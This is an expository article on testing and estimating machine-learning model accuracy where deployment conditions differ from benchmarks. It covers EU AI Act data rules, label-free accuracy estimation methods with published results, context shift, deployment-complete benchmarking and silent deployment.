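These studies compare taxis with human drivers or one city with another. To test a benchmark, someone would have to publish the crash or error rate it predicts before deployment and compare that with the rate observed afterward. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) may come closest to the whole procedure. It estimates how the parameters of driving situations are distributed and generates test cases from those distributions. Its method certifies a car at a stated level of confidence if the car passes every test. Only field data can show whether certified cars then crash as rarely as expected.

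### What European law requires

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to consider where those systems operate. Paragraph 4 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it is meant to be used, to the extent that its purpose requires. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be sufficiently representative and have appropriate statistical properties.

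These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products in Annex I. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk obligations when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

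Cars are largely outside these rules, even though the car industry has a well-developed vocabulary for describing conditions. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment under Section B of Annex I. Only a few parts of the Act apply directly to high-risk systems in those products, and Article 10 is not one of them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

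For the systems it does cover, the law requires less than the six-step procedure. Developers don't have to log conditions, weight a score by frequency or compare a forecast with field results. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, systems trained and tested on data that reflect their intended setting are presumed to meet the requirement in paragraph 4, but the article doesn't specify how closely the data must reflect that setting. A log of conditions would be good evidence of a close match, but a developer without one might argue that a few hundred night images are enough, whether night makes up 5 percent of use or half.

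### Is it worth doing?

The most obvious objection is cost. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) calls it prohibitively expensive to label the type and severity of image damage in real driving data, partly because bad weather often produces several effects at once. Simulation avoids this expense because the type and severity of the damage are set in the software. A builder can also save money by measuring light or rainfall instead of asking people to judge severity, and by collecting real cases only for conditions that are common or dangerous. The simulated part need not be expensive either, since all of *AegisBench* runs on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

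Privacy limits what a site can share. Footage may show faces, number plates or patients. *DRIVE-C* anonymizes its driving clips before adding corruptions so that the two kinds of alteration don't interfere. The weights are less sensitive because a table of light levels and rainfall contains no pictures, though exact times and places could identify someone. A hospital or rescue service could also run the test itself and publish only the model's accuracy in each condition.

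Conditions also change after they are logged. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that carmakers usually gather data with vehicles that carry an older generation of sensors. These data can show which situations occur on the road, but not how well new sensors will handle them. A builder who keeps the weights and the accuracies separate can update either one alone, recounting conditions when the site changes and retesting when the camera or model changes.

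More seriously, a log can't include events that haven't happened. A condition that never appears in 1,000 independent flights could still affect up to about 0.3 percent of all flights, at 95 percent confidence. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) argues that tests of unlikely conditions should match the rare conditions that really occur, but a log has few examples from which to identify them. The safety integrity framework calls for staged experiments on test tracks to cover rare and dangerous situations. The behavioural safety assessment concentrates its tests on riskier situations, leaving out trivial ones and those in which no driver could avoid a crash. A benchmark based on field data would need a supplement of this kind, scored separately because nobody knows how much weight each of its conditions should get.

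Finally, a test built for one site may be useless for comparing models elsewhere. In *RB2*, Dasari, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the same robot pouring task in two laboratory spaces, and the results changed by 20 percent. They propose that each laboratory test a set of standard methods alongside its own, so that researchers can combine the local rankings into a global one. This works well when sites differ in equipment but less well when they differ in conditions, because a global ranking would hide that one model is better by day and another at dusk.

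Builders could instead share each model's accuracy in each condition and let every site apply its own weights. As a compromise for buyers who have no log, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests publishing weighted scores for a few typical deployments beside the plain average. Search drones, for example, might have one score for daytime searches and another for searches that continue after sunset.

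## Can accuracy in use be estimated when no benchmark matches it?

A site with no log of its conditions and no suitable benchmark may still have plenty of unlabelled data. For example, a clinic that has just installed a skin-lesion model takes new photographs every day but doesn't yet know the correct diagnoses. Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from such data. They combine the model's answers on the new data with labelled data from elsewhere, so each method needs an assumption about how the two datasets relate.

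### A threshold on confidence

A model's confidence, the probability it gives its top answer, tends to fall on unfamiliar images, but it is a poor direct estimate of accuracy because modern networks are usually overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, correct for this with a method called average thresholded confidence:

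1. Run the model on labelled examples that resemble its training data, and measure its accuracy.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these examples above it equals the accuracy.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled field data. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a plant app names 900 of 1,000 labelled summer photographs correctly, and its confidence is above 0.62 on exactly 900 of them. The threshold is then 0.62. In January, users send in 1,000 photographs, and the app's confidence is above 0.62 on 700. The estimated accuracy is 70 percent. (These figures are invented.)

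Some answers above the threshold will be wrong and some below it will be right. The true accuracy is

$$P(\text{above})-P(\text{above and wrong})+P(\text{below and right})$$

so the estimate is exact when confident mistakes are as common as hesitant correct answers. Step 2 guarantees this balance for the summer photographs, and the method assumes that it still holds in January. If the app becomes hesitant about plants it still names correctly, the estimate will be too low. If it confidently takes every bare shrub for the same species, the estimate will be too high.

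### One set of data, two possible accuracies

Garg and colleagues prove that every method of this kind depends on some assumption about the shift. An invented example shows why. At one clinic, 10 percent of patients have a disease. A model flags 90 percent of the ill patients and 10 percent of the healthy ones, so it is right 90 percent of the time, and half of the patients it flags are ill. At a second clinic, it flags 50 percent of patients instead of 18 percent. There are at least two possible explanations:

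- The disease is more common at the second clinic, and the model detects it as well as before. Half of the patients must then be ill, and the accuracy is still 90 percent.
- More patients there have features that trigger a flag, but a flag means the same as before. Half of the flagged patients are ill, as are about 1 percent of the others, and the accuracy is 74 percent.

Researchers call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. The model's flags are the same in both, so a method that uses only the flags must be wrong in at least one. Someone who knew which shift had occurred could calculate the accuracy by reweighting the labelled examples, as long as those examples included every kind of case found at the second clinic.

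A change in the relation between input and answer is harder to handle, because the unlabelled data may not change. In the silent test of Epic's sepsis model, for example, the measured AUC changed with the official definition of sepsis. The patient records and the model's scores were identical, so no estimate based on them alone could have revealed the difference.

### Agreement between models

Someone with several models can also use how often they agree. Networks' accuracy under shift often follows a straight line when plotted against their ordinary accuracy, but finding that line normally takes labelled field data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. When accuracy follows a line, the share of examples on which two neural networks give the same answer follows nearly the same line, and counting agreements takes no labels. In its simplest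 form, the method has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy, and each pair's agreement, on ordinary labelled data.
2. Measure each pair's agreement on the unlabelled field data.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line. If the fit is poor, stop.
4. Use the line to convert each network's ordinary accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy in the field.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84 percent of ordinary images and 69 percent of field images, and another pair on 93 and 82 percent. On the probit scale, these are the points (1.0, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.9), which give a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 90 percent is at 1.28 on this scale. The line converts that to 0.72, or about 77 percent. (Two pairs are enough for an example, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues used at least 50 models for each shift.)

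The published slopes and intercepts show how much the two lines differ. The last two columns apply them to a network whose ordinary accuracy is 80 percent.

| Shifted test | Fit of the agreement line (R²) | Accuracy line, with labels | Agreement line, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with software fog | 0.996 | 68% | 69% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 69% | 71% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 74% | 75% |
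| CIFAR-10.2 (a repeat of CIFAR-10) | 0.996 | 64% | 68% |
| iWildCam (new camera sites) | 0.424 | 71% | 60% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.226 | 64% | 65% |

A user could tell from the poor fits for iWildCam and Camelyon17 not to rely on the estimate. On Camelyon17, the two lines nearly coincide, but individual networks are scattered so widely that neither line is much use. CIFAR-10.2 is more troubling because the agreement line fits almost perfectly but is still four points too high. Baek, Jiang and colleagues report that, on datasets where agreement followed a line, their full algorithm was off by two points or less on average.

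The method also works only for neural networks. Other classifiers, such as random forests, often follow the same accuracy line, but their agreement follows a different one. The method requires several models, and a hospital may have bought only one. The threshold method needs just one model, as long as the supplier provides the model's confidence scores.

Agreement between models is misleading when they make the same mistakes. If every network has learned to recognize camels by the sand, they will all label a cow on a beach as a camel. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a minority group made up about 10 percent of the training data and half of the shifted test. A model with 95 percent accuracy on the majority and 45 percent on the minority would score 90 percent on ordinary data and 70 percent on the shifted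 test. Where the training data contained a spurious correlation, the models' scores followed a curve instead of a line, and estimates based on agreement were systematically too high.

### How large are the errors?

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared the models' ranking by estimated accuracy with their ranking by true accuracy, and counted a method as effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. The confidence threshold was effective on 19 datasets and agreement on 20. The table shows some of the correlations.

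| Test data | What changes | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Software corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Software corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| FMoW | Years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 |

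Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that current methods handle synthetic corruptions well but generally fail on natural shifts. That is too sweeping for these two methods, which both did well on ImageNetV2 and FMoW. They did poorly on iWildCam and Camelyon17, where ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide. They are therefore less useful for choosing between models, because they tend to work where the ordinary test already ranks the models nearly correctly.

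The estimates were least accurate on three datasets that test only the group on which models usually do worst. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, that group is blond men. Most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond, and a method based on confidence counts these mistakes as correct answers. To check this explanation, Yu, Li and colleagues divided another dataset into groups by type of object, which created no such spurious correlation. The methods still worked on those groups.

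Rank correlations don't show how far an estimate is from the true accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) measured that distance directly in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Their tool, MOVAL, extends the threshold method by giving each category its own correction, because a single threshold can work for common categories but be wrong for rare ones. It then averages several such estimates. The table gives average errors in points. For the scans, the methods estimated how well the model's outline of an organ or lesion matched the true one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

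| Task and shift | Confidence threshold | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95 synthetic shifts | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 95 synthetic shifts | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions, 7 real datasets | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart scans, 65 synthetic shifts | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Heart scans, 4 real sites | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate scans, 83 synthetic shifts | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate scans, 5 real datasets | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, 83 synthetic shifts | 15.3 | 2.1 |
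| Brain lesions, 12 real scanners | 40.5 | **25.5** |

MOVAL was about as accurate on real shifts as on synthetic ones for the heart and prostate, but not for brain lesions. A hospital that had checked MOVAL only on software-altered brain scans would have expected an estimation error of about two points but got an error of 25 points. A method for estimating accuracy can therefore have the same mismatch between test and use as the models it assesses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each type of task, and these combinations may suit the study's datasets better than new datasets.

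Accuracy is not always harder to estimate under natural shifts than under synthetic ones. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the threshold method was off by 12.0 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10 and 14.1 on synthetic ones. On ImageNet, it was off by about 2.5 points on both. The paper's own method, FRAP, blends the tested model's predictions with those of an outside model, CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how well the tested model matches the blend. Over 18 test sets, FRAP was off by 6.5 points on average and the threshold method by 8.5. FRAP's advantage depends on how well the outside model handles the subject matter. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and the threshold method by 10.3.

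A useful comparison is with labelling a few field cases. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent, an estimate from n randomly chosen cases is off by an average of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}}$$

Labelling 15 randomly chosen photographs would give an accuracy estimate with an average error of about 8 points, which matches the threshold method on skin lesions, and labelling 67 would match MOVAL's 3.9. A random sample also needs no assumption about the shift. For a single site, label-free estimation may therefore save only an afternoon of a specialist's time. It is more useful when a company monitors hundreds of sites every week or when the true diagnosis takes months to emerge. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues themselves recommend labelling a small sample when the shift is severe, and suggest that strong disagreement among MOVAL's separate estimates may indicate such a shift.

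### Why the data changed

Whether to trust an accuracy estimate made without labels depends on why the field data differ. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its images look different, but this doesn't change which of them show tumours. If the hospital changes how it defines a disease, some of the correct diagnoses change even though the images look the same. The staff would know which of these had happened, but it may not be possible to tell from the data alone.

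In *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, Groh (2022) uses the term context shift for a meaningful change in how people create, collect or select data, and argues that distribution shift is only a symptom of it. For example, photographs of phones from before 2010 might show flip phones, while those from after 2018 show smartphones. A statistical comparison would show that the pictures differ, but not that the cause was a change in technology that will continue.

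Groh describes a network for classifying facial expressions that was 48.6 percent accurate on one benchmark and 94.8 percent on another, the lowest and highest of its scores. The scores alone don't show which is closest to its accuracy in use. Groh also discusses a benchmark for detecting deepfakes, which are videos altered to make people appear to do or say things they didn't. It contains 128,154 videos of unknown actors making uncontroversial statements. The leading model on that benchmark gave a deepfake of Kim Jong-un a 2 percent chance of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin an 8 percent chance. Two videos are weak evidence, but harmful deepfakes are more likely to show politicians than unknown actors.

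Groh proposes three remedies. The first is to ask people who know the task which conditions are likely to matter, and then to test those. This worked for skin disease, where experts had reason to expect more errors on dark skin because one well-known evaluation included only one person with the darkest of six skin types. A more diverse dataset later confirmed those errors. But intuition misses subtle changes. Groh notes that accuracy fell when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, although the new photographs did not obviously differ in content.

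The second remedy is a benchmark that keeps changing. Its builders specify how to produce the data, such as who labels them and which cases to include, and then test models on new batches. The spread of scores over many batches is more informative than one score, and a model can't do well by fitting one fixed test. However, a change in the score may come from the new batch instead of the model, so the builders also need to run an older model on that batch to tell the difference. New batches are also useful to a particular site only if the specified process resembles how the site's own data are produced.

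The third option is for developers to state where they have tested a model and where its performance is unknown. This takes almost no effort and could stop a clinic from using a model on patients unlike those in the test. But the clinic couldn't use this information to estimate how accurate the model would be on its patients.

### When a score leaves the decision open

A buyer usually needs a decision more than an exact accuracy. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, ask whether a benchmark's results are enough to determine that decision. Let E(s) be the benchmark evidence about a candidate s, which could be a model, a material or a single case, and let D(s) be the right decision about it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if there is a rule φ such that

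$$D(s)=\phi\big(E(s)\big)$$

for every candidate. If two candidates have the same evidence but need different decisions, no such rule exists. For instance, two street-scene models might both score 90 percent in clear weather, while one is right 40 percent of the time at night and the other 60 percent. No analysis of the clear-weather score can tell a buyer which one to use after dark.

Mansouri and Arai tested whether a classifier's result on a clean image of a handwritten digit can show if it will also be right when the image is corrupted. They used eight classifiers and four corruptions, including noise and blur. The evidence was the classifier's answer on the clean image, whether that answer was right, and roughly how confident the classifier was. In the median test, this evidence was not enough to tell whether the classifier would be right under corruption for 22.7 percent of cases.

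Mansouri and Arai's main example uses JARVIS, a public collection of materials data with a benchmark for predicting formation energy, which is related to how stable a material is. They used predicted formation energies to decide whether a material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeds 1 electronvolt. For each new material, they looked up known materials with similar predicted formation energies and followed the majority. Averaged over 15 prediction models, these decisions were wrong for 20.3 percent of materials.

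They then tried a more cautious rule, which accepted a decision if all the similar materials supported it and otherwise required obtaining the band gap itself. Wrong decisions fell to 0.128 percent. However, the rule settled only 2.46 percent of materials from the benchmark evidence, so nearly all the improvement came from obtaining band gaps for the other 97.5 percent. About one in 20 of the decisions based on the benchmark evidence was still wrong. The rule pays off if obtaining a band gap costs less than 20.7 percent of the cost of a wrong decision.

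Formation energy unsurprisingly doesn't determine band gap, and Mansouri and Arai say that showing this was not their aim. Their definition is also strict, because one exception among a thousand similar candidates makes the evidence incomplete, though most buyers would accept that risk. They therefore offer a version that accounts for how serious errors are. A robustness benchmark should likewise measure whatever could change the decision. A buyer who needs a camera for night work learns more from 100 night images than from another 10,000 taken by day. Staged evaluation applies similar reasoning to language models by checking the assumptions that fail in a particular deployment.

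### Running a model silently

Developers can obtain the missing evidence through silent deployment, also called shadow mode. They run the model on live data and record its answers, but nobody sees or acts on them. When the true outcomes arrive, the developers compare them with the recorded answers.

A silent run uses the site's own mix of cases, so nobody has to estimate how often each condition occurs. It also includes problems that a cleaned test set leaves out. The system that looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy, for instance, did much worse in its silent run than on stored notes. Doctors don't see the alerts during a silent run, so they can't respond to a correct warning by changing the treatment. Such a change could prevent the predicted problem and make the warning look like a false alarm.

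The outcomes can still be incomplete. Doctors take tissue samples only from skin lesions they find suspicious. If a silent model flags a different lesion, nobody tests it, and the record won't show whether the model found a cancer or made a mistake. Independent specialists could review a random sample of all lesions, including those that neither the doctor nor the model flagged. A short run also covers only the conditions that occur during it, so three months in summer won't show how accurate a street camera's model is in snow.

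Silent deployment works less well for systems whose actions change what happens next. A driving model that runs silently receives images from the route the human driver took. If the model would have braked earlier or turned the other way, the next images don't show the situation it would have faced. The developer can compare individual decisions with the driver's, but can't tell whether the model would have completed the journey safely.

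A silent run also can't show how people would respond to the model. In the medical trial, it would have missed the part of the loss that came from what participants did with the answers. Nor can it show whether nurses would ignore frequent false alarms or patients would recover sooner. Measuring those effects requires a further experiment, like the one that followed the immunotherapy system's silent run, in which at least some users, preferably chosen at random, see the answers.
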